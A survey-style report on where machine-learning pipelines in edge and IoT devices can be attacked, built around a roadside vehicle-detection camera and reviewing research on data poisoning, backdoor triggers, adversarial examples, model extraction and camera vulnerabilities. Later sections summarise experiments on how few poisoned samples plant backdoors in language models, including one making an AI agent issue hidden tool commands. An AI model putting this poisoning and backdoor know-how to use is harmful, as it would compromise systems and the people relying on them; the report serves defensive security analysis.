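# Where machine-learning pipelines are exposed to attack in edge and IoT deployments

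## The pipeline from sensor to decision, and who can alter each part of it

Edge machine learning runs a trained model on or near the device that gathers the data, so that a phone, car or factory sensor can reach a decision without first sending everything to a data centre. Engineers call this *edge inference*. Much of the hardware belongs to the Internet of Things (IoT), the wide range of physical objects that have sensors, a processor and a network connection. Organisations use edge inference because it cuts delay, saves bandwidth and keeps working when the connection drops. They usually train the models elsewhere, in the cloud or on their own servers, as the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes in guidance that took effect in July 2026, and the devices often still rely on the cloud for new versions.

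Before a model on a device processes its first live input, people have collected and labelled data, trained the model, shrunk it and shipped it. These steps make up the machine-learning pipeline, and someone who can change one of them may be able to change what the device does.

### One camera, from light to alert

In a pole-mounted camera that detects passing vehicles, an image sensor turns light into frames, each a grid of numbers. The maker collects some frames from cameras already in the field, and people label them by drawing a box round each vehicle and recording its type. Software then pre-processes the frames by cropping them to a fixed size and scaling the pixel values to a fixed range. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model's boxes come close to the labellers'.

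The finished weights often need more memory than the camera has, so the maker converts them. The most common method is *quantisation*, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives 8 or 4 bits, instead of the usual 32, as typical. Conversion can shrink a model enough to run on a microcontroller. The plate reader in STMicroelectronics' *Number plate recognition (ANPR) based on vision AI by Irida Labs* runs on a microcontroller board at 3.1 to 6 frames a second, though only for plates 0.75 to 2 metres away, which would suit a car-park barrier better than a main road. STMicroelectronics' free conversion tool turns a trained network into C code, so on a chip like this the model becomes part of the program.

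The maker then sends out the converted model as an *over-the-air update*, meaning new firmware, software or weights delivered over a network or radio link, ideally with a signature that the camera can check. The deployed cameras that run the same product, and usually the same model, form a *fleet*. On the pole, the camera applies the same pre-processing to each live frame and runs the model, which outputs boxes with confidence scores. The camera passes on the boxes that score above a threshold, further software reads the plate, and a match with a watch list sends an alert to the police.

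Products split this work in different ways. Flock Safety has cameras in thousands of US communities. Qualcomm (2020), which makes the chip, describes a unit built around a phone-class module that runs Android, with a cellular link, solar charging and remote software updates. According to a Flock Safety product sheet, the camera sends images of passing vehicles to the cloud, where software reads the plate and identifies the colour and make. The table below assumes a camera that detects vehicles on board.

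| Stage | Asset | Holder | Who can write to it in normal operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor signal | The scene in view; raw pixel values | The camera | Anyone who can put something in front of the lens |
| Collection | Stored frames with time and place | The maker's cloud storage | Every camera that uploads; the maker's data staff |
| Labelling | Boxes and class names | The maker or a labelling contractor | Labellers and those who review their work |
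| Pre-processing | Cropping and scaling code, with its settings | The maker's code store, with a copy on each camera | The maker's engineers; authors of the image libraries they use |
| Training | Training code, starting weights, finished weights | The maker, often on rented servers | Engineers; suppliers of pretrained models and libraries |
| Conversion | Conversion tool, quantised weights | The maker's build server | Build engineers; the supplier of the tool |
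| Distribution | Update package, signing key | The maker's update server | Release staff who can use the key |
| Edge inference | Installed weights, thresholds, device keys | The camera | The update service; technicians with administrator access |
| Action | Detections, alerts, watch lists | The maker's cloud and the police | The cameras; police staff who edit the lists |

Many of the people in the last column do not work for the maker. 404 Media's *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, which drew on material that Flock exposed by accident, reports that workers in the Philippines hired through the freelance site Upwork reviewed and classified footage for the company's algorithms. Nothing in the article suggests that any of them mislabelled footage on purpose, but a dishonest labeller could corrupt the training data without breaking into any system, because labelling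 that data is the job. Police customers can alter the end of the pipeline through the custom watch lists advertised in the product sheet. They have much less control over the cameras. Flock Safety (2025) states that it owns and maintains the devices on their behalf, so a police force has to wait for the company to repair them.

Security flaws can let unauthorized people alter parts of the pipeline. *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) documents 51 findings about Flock's devices and software, up from the 45 vulnerabilities Gaines counted in the first release. The findings include weaknesses in debug settings and in the software that starts the device. Flock Safety replied that exploiting them would take physical access and close knowledge of the hardware, but at least one recorded flaw seems to contradict this. The US National Vulnerability Database's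 *CVE-2025-59403 Detail* describes an administrative interface on three of the company's camera models that required no authentication, so an attacker on the same local or wireless network could run commands on the device. Such an attacker may also be able to change settings or model files.

An attacker can alter more than the model's weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats in IoT and Edge Cloud* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists pre-processing logic, calibration parameters and updates among the assets that need protection, because an attacker can corrupt them without breaking into the system in the traditional sense. The scene in front of the lens is the extreme case, since a driver can change it without a password.

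### Device, gateway and cloud

Edge deployments typically have three tiers. In a camera network, the device tier is the camera on the pole. The middle tier is a gateway or edge server, perhaps in a roadside cabinet, which takes the streams of several cameras and runs a larger model than any of them could hold. The cloud stores footage, trains models and issues updates. Some products skip the middle tier. Flock's camera can do so because it has its own cellular link. Cherappa and colleagues add that trust in such systems is fragmented among different parties, so protecting the whole chain depends on several organisations coordinating their controls.

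Training mostly happens in the cloud, but two techniques let a device in the street change the model. In *federated learning*, the cameras keep their footage, compute changes to the weights locally and send only these updates to a server, which averages them. *Continual learning* updates a deployed model on new data without retraining it from scratch, for instance so that a detector trained in summer also works in snow.

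That device differs from a server first in that people can touch it. A server sits behind a locked door, but someone with a ladder can take down a camera that hangs over a public road. *Trustworthy Edge AI* (Sen and Dasgupta, 2026) lists the extraction of cryptographic keys and the installation of malicious firmware among the results of such exposure. Someone who has the device can also measure *side channels*, the power use, electromagnetic emission or timing that reveals what a chip is computing. One countermeasure is a *trusted execution environment*, a region of the processor that the device's own operating system cannot read or change, but many microcontroller-class devices don't fully support one.

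Limited memory and power restrict the defences as much as the model. Encryption and anomaly detection compete with the camera's main job for the same processor and battery, so Sen and Dasgupta suggest light protections on the sensor and heavier ones on the gateway. When the link drops, the camera keeps making decisions but can't receive patches or send logs until the connection returns. These problems get worse with age, because embedded firmware can go unpatched for long periods and accumulate exploitable flaws. Gaines reported end-of-life components in the equipment he examined. A fleet that has grown over several years may also contain several generations of hardware, each needing its own converted model and patch.

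### The vocabulary of attacks

*Poisoning* means altering training data or model updates so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. If a labeller marks enough vans as empty road, the camera's model will fail to detect them.

A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. The camera might detect every car correctly except those with a certain yellow sticker on the boot. Vassilev and colleagues trace the method to BadNets, a 2017 attack in which the researchers added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class. A backdoored model can do well on ordinary pictures, so testing it on them may not expose the backdoor.

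An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker alters at inference time to make an otherwise sound model get it wrong, without changing the model itself. For example, an attacker might print a pattern on a car that makes the detector miss it. Adversarial attacks, like backdoors, are usually measured by *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the attacker's intended output. If the attacker wants the car to go undetected and the detector misses it in 70 of 100 frames, the rate is 70%.

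*Model extraction* is copying a model's weights or behaviour. A thief could read the weights from a stolen camera's storage. Someone who can submit pictures and see the model's answers could train an imitation on those answers.

Two further terms describe how much damage an attack does. *Reach* is the number of devices one successful attack affects, so paint on a single lens has a reach of one. *Persistence* is how long the effect lasts after the attacker stops acting, and what it takes to remove it. The paint stays until a technician cleans the lens, and altered weights stay until someone replaces them with good ones.

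### Sorting attacks by what the attacker can change

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew the basic division at a time when the systems at risk were spam filters and network intrusion detectors. They start from the standard description of supervised learning:

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f\in F}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in S}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *S* is the training set of inputs *x* with labels *y*, *F* is the family of models being considered, and the loss *ℓ* is a penalty that equals zero when the model's answer matches the label. Training picks the model *f\** with the smallest total penalty. A *causative* attack changes *f\** by changing the pairs in *S*. In an *exploratory* attack, the attacker probes the finished model, or analyses it offline, to learn where it goes wrong, without interfering with training.

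Their scheme has two more axes. The first is how specific an attack is, which ranges continuously from targeting one or a few inputs to being indiscriminate. The second is whether it violates integrity or availability. Against an intrusion detector, an integrity attack lets an intrusion pass as normal, while an availability attack causes so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. For the camera, a targeted integrity attack hides one particular car, and an indiscriminate availability attack produces so many missed and phantom vehicles that the operators switch the system off.

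Barreno and colleagues also noted that a system that never stops learning gives an adversary a chance to steer how its predictions change, and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice because the predictions are meant to change over time. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues soon measured the effect of a causative attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They made the SpamBayes filter useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

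The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 keeps the split, calling the two parts the training stage and the deployment stage. It treats predictive AI, which includes a vehicle detector, separately from generative AI. Alongside integrity and availability, Vassilev and colleagues list privacy compromise as a third attacker's goal, which covers leaks about the training data and the model itself, including model extraction. Availability attacks now also include energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume far more time and power, a particular problem for a solar-powered camera.

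The larger addition is a list of six attacker capabilities, which fits the table of writers above fairly well. A labeller controls training data, and a passer-by controls testing data, meaning the inputs that the deployed model receives. The supplier of a pretrained model has model control, and a device that sends updates in federated learning has it in part. Source code control extends to third-party libraries, and query access means submitting inputs and seeing the predictions. The sixth entry, label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker supplies training samples but cannot choose their labels. A driver who repeatedly passes the camera with an odd pattern on the bonnet works under that limit, because somebody else will label the pictures. In this scheme, a backdoor attack normally requires control of both training and testing data, since the attacker has to plant the pattern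 and later show it to the model.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' knowledge separately. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries return, and a grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. An attacker may move from one grade to another. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe that a realistic adversary of a language model may begin with one kind of access and use it to obtain more. The same applies to someone who first queries a camera's model and then steals a camera.

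Neither scheme fully covers a break-in on an edge device. An intruder who uses the unauthenticated interface to install a backdoored model on a single camera has not touched the training data but has done more than probe, so the act fits neither half of the 2006 division. The NIST taxonomy classes the altered model as model poisoning but has no entry for the break-in, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. Cherappa and colleagues instead sort threats to IoT systems by pipeline stage, and claim that the consequences follow this order: poisoning and backdoors introduced in the cloud spread through the entire fleet, while adversarial inputs affect their immediate surroundings.

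## Three views of where the greatest exposure lies

A device maker with a limited security budget has to decide which part of the pipeline to protect first, and researchers give three different answers. Cherappa and colleagues would start upstream, because one alteration there can reach the entire fleet. A team at the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory starts with the single captured device. Others, including researchers at the security company CrowdStrike and at Sandia National Laboratories, expect most attackers to ignore the mathematics of machine learning and use ordinary software flaws or old tricks. The three groups assume different things about what the attacker already has, so their conclusions are hard to compare without a common measure.

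### Early stages first

An alteration made upstream travels with the model. Cherappa and colleagues point out that it can lie dormant until deployment and grow afterwards, because each retraining on corrupted labels may strengthen the planted behaviour. The effects of a short period of poisoning can also persist after it is discovered. If the camera's maker tuned the alert threshold on two weeks of bad data, deleting the data does not correct the threshold. In comparing ways to steal or disable a model, they apply the label "fleet-wide compromise" only to access to the pipeline or the update channel. They count the theft of weights from a device as the loss of that one artefact.

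Their survey states this order without measuring it. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, the Intel researchers Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) give a reason for it. They go through the assets of an AI system and ask which processes can read each asset, and which can write to it, at each stage. For the assets that matter most here, their answers are roughly as follows.

| Asset | Collection | Training | Deployment |
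|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read and write | Read only | Absent |
| Model weights | Absent | Written | Read only |
| Inputs | Written by the collection process | Read in batches | Written by the user |

The argument depends on the row for the weights. A deployed camera reads its weights to process each frame but never changes them, so an attacker who corrupts one frame makes that frame's result wrong but leaves the model intact for the next. Training has to write the weights, so whatever an attacker slips into training stays in the product. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues conclude more generally that an attacker who wants to change an asset permanently must tamper with it outside the processes that only read it.

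Lasting damage therefore depends on write access, and the order of the stages is only a rough guide to which processes have it. Some early processes are also read-only. The software that checks a finished dataset, for example, loads the data without saving it again, so altering the data inside that check has no lasting effect. An attacker would do better to falsify the check's criteria or results to lead the engineers to change the data themselves.

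An attack early in the pipeline persists, but it also gives the attacker less control over the result. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues grade the power to write in three levels, which are arbitrary changes, limited changes and influence, and they note that it usually weakens as it passes downstream. A person who can rewrite the whole training set still only influences the model, because the training algorithm determines the weights. In one of their examples, an edge camera stores frames locally before sending them to a central server. Someone who alters the scene or the stored frames can make only limited changes to the dataset, because selection and pre-processing follow.

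"Read only" describes how the inference software normally treats the model. An intruder with administrator rights can still overwrite the weights, though only on one camera at a time, and federated and continual learning let deployed devices change the model by design. Even without these techniques, many makers collect data from deployed devices for the next round of training, so an image that fools a camera may end up in the training data for the next model. The read/write argument is strongest for products that ship with a frozen model and send back no data for training.

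### The device first

*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) begins with an attacker who has obtained one unit and extracted its model. The attacker can run that copy on their own computer and try as many altered inputs as they like, unobserved, until one reliably fools it. Every other unit runs the same model, so the same input should fool them all.

The attacker may also extract firmware and communication protocols from the captured unit, which help him attack the remaining devices by conventional means. The maker can revoke a stolen camera's keys but cannot recall weights that somebody has already copied. Oesch and colleagues worry most that the attacker might then plant backdoors, this time from the device end of the pipeline.

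If they are right, an attack at inference can spread beyond its immediate surroundings, contrary to what Cherappa and colleagues claim. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Cherappa and colleagues also say that a stolen copy of the model lets an attacker tune his inputs offline, but they don't extend the point to the rest of the fleet.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, measured how well such attacks transfer between devices. They focused mainly on phone apps, where an attacker can download the app and unpack the model without stealing anything. They built adversarial examples on one copy of an image classifier and tested them on the copies that other devices would run. Adversarial training, which hardens a model by showing it adversarial examples during training, blocked 0% of them because the attacker also has the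 hardened model and can attack it directly.

Giving each device a separately retrained model helped more, but it blocked only about 44% of the attacks at the weakest strength tested and 30% at the strongest. Manufacturers therefore can't solve the problem just by training several versions of a model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their own defence, which gives every device a differently scrambled version of one master model. Adversarial examples built from one device's version fooled other devices about 46% of the time, while those built from the master succeeded 80% of the time. When devices differ in this way, an attacker gains more from stealing the manufacturer's master model than from stealing a version off a deployed device, which favours protecting the early stages of the pipeline.

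These experiments changed the pixels of digital images and counted any wrong answer as a success. To attack street cameras, the attacker would have to print the pattern and get it in front of each lens. What he learns from a stolen model applies to the whole fleet, but he or an accomplice still has to go to each camera to change how it behaves. A backdoor in an official update is installed on every camera along with the update.

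Oesch and colleagues leave that case out of their main scenario, which assumes an honest model owner and a sound release process. They acknowledge separately that an officially released model may contain a backdoor and would still pass checks on its origin. Their argument is therefore strongest for a maker that has already secured its own servers.

### Ordinary software first

Most research on adversarial examples relies on gradients, which show how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's error. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, asked whether attackers outside the laboratory use gradients too. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients.

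Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 samples, and experts had to sort them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers found evasion techniques known for decades in a small subset of the others.

Apruzzese and colleagues' explanation is that attackers choose the easiest route to their goal. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams used 320 and 608 queries and relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that practitioners have therefore not made defences against adversarial machine learning a priority.

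Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, apply similar reasoning to the whole life of an AI system. They judge that an attacker who already has access to a system will often find a conventional attack on its AI component more practical than a mathematical one. Their examples include a malicious package with the same name as a PyTorch component, model files that run hidden code when loaded, and errors in TensorFlow's build pipeline that could have let an outsider produce malicious releases. Passwords are another point of exposure. Oesch and colleagues themselves mention the 2021 breach of the camera company Verkada, in which poor basic security gave hackers access to 150,000 live cameras. Their account does not suggest that the hackers had to fool a model.

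Many papers repeat the claim that real attackers avoid gradients, but it rests on less evidence than their number suggests. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the claim about network intrusion detectors but cites Apruzzese and colleagues, as do Smith and Ingram. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question on their closing slide with "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their data concern phishing, where the attacker can rewrite a web page until it gets through. Incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and understood, so a car that a camera fails to detect leaves no record.

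*A No-Defense Defense* attributes the absence of gradient attacks partly to real attackers being unable to see inside the deployed model. That premise is reasonable for a detector on a company's own network, but it fails at the edge, where someone who owns the phone or has physically removed the camera may be able to read the weights.

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris strongly favor ordinary security. But after reviewing eight supposedly real-world attacks, they conclude that models hardened against adversarial inputs are worthwhile mainly after a data theft or when the maker ships the model to users who can take it apart. Cylance's antivirus product, for example, ran on home computers, and outsiders worked out its list of trusted files. Adding text from that list to malware made the detector pass it as harmless.

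An ordinary software flaw can also lead to the other kinds of attack. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that conventional vulnerabilities often serve as entry points for attacks on the AI itself. For example, planting a malicious package on the maker's build server is a conventional attack, but it gives the attacker upstream write access to the model that every camera will receive. The view that ordinary software is the greatest exposure is mostly a claim about how attackers get in, and once inside they may do as much damage as supporters of either other view fear.

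### Counting harmful decisions

Raff and colleagues rank threats by *risk exposure*, the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. They put the probability of poisoning near zero and that of evasion, their term for adversarial examples, at low to medium when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model. The ratings are their own judgement about an average company. For a fleet of devices, it helps to split the cost into parts that somebody could measure:

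$$H = p \times s \times D \times r \times T$$

*H* is the expected number of harmful decisions. The other letters stand for:

- *p*, the chance that the attacker gets the access he needs;
- *s*, the chance that the attack works on the deployed model when a triggering input arrives, which is the attack success rate under field conditions;
- *D*, the number of devices affected, or reach;
- *r*, the number of triggering inputs per device per day;
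- *T*, the number of days until someone removes the attack, which measures persistence.

In an adversarial attack, the triggering input is the altered input. The figures in the next table are illustrative and do not describe a real fleet.

| Attack | *p* | *s* | *D* | *r* | *T* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | 0.01 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 180 | 16.2 |
| Attack on one device | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
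| Adversarial pattern from a stolen model, used across the fleet | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 180 | 540 |
| Backdoor triggered by a common object | 0.01 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 1 | 180 | 16,200 |

The backdoor with a rare trigger remains on 10,000 devices for six months, but its expected harm is only about a quarter of that from an attack that affects one device for ten days. If each camera receives one triggering input per thousand days on average, and these inputs arrive at random, about five in six cameras would never receive one before the maker replaced the model. The two attacks would cause equal expected harm if each camera received a triggering input once every 270 days.

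The ranking is just as sensitive to *p*. If the chance of getting into the training pipeline were 3.7% instead of 1%, the rare-trigger backdoor would match the one-device attack, and nobody knows the real chance to within a few percentage points. The average also doesn't show how bad a successful attack would be. A successful backdoor causes about 1,620 harmful decisions, and a successful one-device attack causes 120. A maker that could survive the smaller number but not the larger might sensibly guard the training pipeline anyway.

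The stolen-model row supports the view that the greatest exposure is at the device. It has the same *r* and *T* as the rare-trigger backdoor and a lower *s*, yet its expected harm is 33 times as high, because removing one camera is much easier than getting into the maker's training system. The estimate also assumes that somebody carries the pattern past the fleet's cameras ten times a day for half a year.

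The formula counts every harmful decision equally, although missing a stolen car matters more than misreading a van. It also treats the five factors as independent, but at least two of them are not.

### Where a backdoor is present and where it acts

The two backdoor rows differ only in *r*, which changes the result a thousandfold. The update server determines which devices have the backdoor, but the harm depends on what appears in front of their cameras. Attacks early in the pipeline can therefore reach the most devices and still do little damage.

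Even a fully visible trigger may fail to activate a backdoor. *DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested backdoors in an object detector, including the BadNets attack, which uses a small patch as its trigger. In one test, the patch was meant to make the detector label everything in the picture "person". It worked on about 85% of attempts when it appeared exactly where it had been during training, but the rate was about 4% when averaged over positions across the whole picture. A driver who puts such a patch on his car's boot as a sticker has little control over where it will appear in the frame.

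Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a mug as the trigger. They photographed it from several angles and pasted it into training pictures at various sizes and positions, so that the detector would respond to the object itself. They say any real-world object could be used instead. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a trained detector for others to download and doesn't choose where it will run. The value of *r* therefore depends on the site as much as on the attack. A mug may not pass a road camera for months, while in an office kitchen it would trigger the same backdoor all day.

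In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public image collections for everyday objects that could serve as backdoor triggers. They looked for objects that often appear beside other objects, then relabelled pictures containing them to train a backdoor into a classifier. Jeans, chairs and wheels were all usable triggers. With triggers from one of the collections, the models gave the attacker's answer on 68% of pictures containing the trigger. Their accuracy on ordinary pictures was 72%, compared with 79% for models without a backdoor.

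Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers related to people, such as hands and eyes, because these are so common that they would activate the backdoor by accident. A wheel would cause the same problem for a traffic camera.

Accidental activations give the attacker away, so *T* depends on *r*. In the common-object example, a successful backdoor would cause 9,000 wrong decisions a day across the fleet, which the maker could hardly overlook for six months. If engineers withdrew the model after two days, the attacker would lose the backdoor and the expected harm would fall from 16,200 to 180, which is still three times the figure for the one-device attack.

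An attacker who wants to keep a backdoor needs a trigger that is rare in ordinary life and available when he wants it. *FIGhost* (2025), a study of fluorescent-ink triggers for traffic-sign recognition, explains why this is difficult with physical objects. A trigger left in place affects every target, so the attacker can't control when the backdoor activates, and he has to risk being seen when he returns to remove it.

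A low count of odd decisions is weak evidence that a model is clean, because a backdoor with a rare trigger produces few of them. Defenders who find a backdoor on every device can say little about the harm until they know what triggers it. Published experiments and incident records can narrow the estimates for each of the five factors, though few address more than one or two.

| Question | Factors it mainly concerns |
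|---|---|
| How much corrupted data does an attacker need? | *p* |
| What happens when someone alters a pre-processing function that handles every input? | *r* and *D* |
| Does planted behaviour survive further training? | *T* |
| Does a backdoor still work after quantisation, pruning and compilation? | *s* |
| What does a signature on an update protect? | *p* and *D* |
| How far do attacks through sensors and radio reach? | *D* and *r* |
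| When does one captured unit expose the whole fleet? | *D* |
| Which attacks have people recorded in the field? | *p* |

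## Data collection: how much corrupted data an attacker needs

An attacker's chance of corrupting enough training data depends heavily on how much the attack requires. If a backdoor requires a tenth of a camera maker's footage, the attacker practically needs broad access to its storage servers, but may need only one camera if twenty clips are enough. Published experiments, which measure different attacks, support figures across this whole range. Researchers also disagree about whether the number of corrupted samples matters or their share of the dataset.

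### Routes into the dataset

An attacker does not need to break in to stage a scene in front of a camera whose maker collects its footage. *CIS-BA* (2025) tested a trigger of this kind, a person holding an umbrella overhead, on the object detector YOLOv3. The attack's success rose with the share of training samples that contained the scene and levelled off above 0.9%, while the detector kept working normally on other scenes. However, an attacker who only stages scenes cannot control how others label them.

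An attacker who controls the sensor or the software behind it can alter readings before the device uploads them. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, altered accelerometer and gyroscope signals like those that phones and smartwatches send to a cloud service. Their software added a small disturbance, different for every reading, to make the service's classifier give the answer the attacker chose. The attack succeeded on 91% of samples in a dataset for recognising people by their gait, and on 97% and 98% in two datasets of everyday activities.

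Chathoth and Lee use the word "backdoor" in their title, but they trained the classifiers on clean signals and altered only the inputs, so this report classes their attacks as adversarial examples. Their "trigger data percentage", which they varied from 2% to 70%, is the share of the data they used to train the software that generates the disturbances, not the share of training data they poisoned. Their results therefore don't show how many corrupted readings an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. However, they altered the signals at the same point where a wearable's maker would gather data for its next model.

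Data is also exposed on its way to storage. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists man-in-the-middle attacks alongside data poisoning. In a man-in-the-middle attack, someone between two communicating systems reads or changes what they exchange. Encrypting and authenticating uploads protects against an outsider on the network, but not against a device that sends false data itself.

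Labellers can corrupt data from the entire fleet without touching a device. Attackers can also poison public datasets remotely, which matters because many device makers start from weights that somebody else trained on pictures from the web. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that this is cheap. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

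Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for $60. For $1,000, they could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. They could not have changed the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's own list. They also described an attack on datasets that copy Wikipedia at predictable times. A malicious edit made just before the copy stays in the dataset even if a moderator reverts it minutes later.

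### What control of the labels adds

An attacker who can change labels may only want to make the model less accurate. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives how few wrong labels this can take in the worst case. To force an error rate of *ε*, the attacker picks a region that contains a share *ε* of the data and flips slightly more than half of its labels. A learner that minimises training error then fits the flipped labels, which are now the majority, and misclassifies the whole region. The attacker needs to corrupt only a little over *ε*/2 of the sample, so flipping just over 2% of the labels can produce a 4% error rate.

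*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compared label flipping with backdoors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small greyscale pictures. Flipping labels visibly reduced accuracy. Backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of pictures containing the trigger, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, with a fifth of the training set poisoned.

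Backdoors are much harder to plant when the attacker doesn't control the labels. In a *clean-label* attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class, the one the model is meant to output when the backdoor is triggered, so their labels remain correct. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that two such attacks succeeded on only 48% and 2% of attempts when 10% of the target class was poisoned, and the researchers had to raise the share to 50% for their main tests.

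### Robot arms and road scenes

Some of the attacks that use the least corrupted data come from robotics, where a model learns a task from recordings of a person steering a robotic arm, with the recorded movements as labels. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested two commercial arms, each on a sorting task and a packing task. They altered 10% of the demonstrations, or five recordings. In each, they placed an ordinary workshop object at the edge of the scene and changed part of the movement so that, for example, the arm dropped a screw while lifting it.

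The arms made the planned mistake in 36 of 40 runs with the object in view, and completed 37 of 40 runs correctly without it. Ten runs for each combination of arm and task is a small sample, and the researchers did not test a smaller share of poisoned recordings. Still, one dishonest contractor could make five recordings in an afternoon. Each recording contains a long sequence of camera frames and movements, so five recordings hold much more data than five photographs.

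In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attacked semantic segmentation models, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as car, road or pavement. Their main dataset, BDD100K, has 10,000 driving images labelled for this task. The attacker adds a simple shape, such as a faint circle, to some training images and relabels the target's pixels, for instance from "car" to "road". With 5% of the training images poisoned, the models gave the attacker's label to 85–93% of the targeted pixels, depending on the type of attack. With 20% poisoned, the range was 91–98%, which matches the paper's headline results.

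The attack worked better on targets that appeared more often in the dataset. At the headline setting, it made the model label 94% of car pixels as road, but only 1% of train pixels. Zhang, Tian and colleagues attribute this difference to the small number of trains in the images. A rare class may resist this kind of poisoning because the attacker has few examples to relabel.

The results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the models keep their ordinary performance. ConvNeXt-T's segmentation score stayed close to its clean value of 0.63, but PSPNet's fell from 0.59 to as low as 0.49, a drop that a maker with a good test set should notice.

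### Count or fraction

All these results give the poisoned data as a percentage. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, a maker can protect itself by collecting more clean data, since the attacker then has to corrupt more too. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do, but kept the number of poisoned documents fixed. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

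Souly and colleagues found that an attack succeeded with 250 poisoned documents at every model size they tested, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success of a fixed number of poisoned ones.

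*SilentCall* (2026) also supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. It reports 161 training runs on a four-billion-parameter language model, using a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue hidden commands to its software tools. The model never acquired the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and the attack often succeeded with about 1,000 or more. The threshold clearly varies with the behaviour and the training method, so the figure of 250 does not apply in every case.

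Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, including 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label "7". When they put the patch on digits that had never carried it in training, the network classified 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

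Their explanation is that the poisoned pictures alone leave two possible reasons for the label "7", the patch and the digit itself, and the clean pictures rule out the digit. However, in a similar experiment with a language model, Clarke and colleagues found that the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples.

The fraction does matter for an attacker who wants to make a model generally worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted various shares of the text used to train language models and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law:

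$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here *Δ* is the relative rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, *ε* is the poisoned fraction, and *C* and *a* are fitted constants. In a simple theory, training minimises a weighted average of the losses on clean and poisoned data:

$$L_{\varepsilon}=(1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}+\varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}$$

When a small fraction *ε* of the training data is poisoned, the model's weights shift in proportion to *ε*. Because the loss on clean data is flat at its minimum, the damage grows only with *ε*², so doubling the clean data while the poison stays fixed would cut the damage to about a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time, which this simple theory does not predict.

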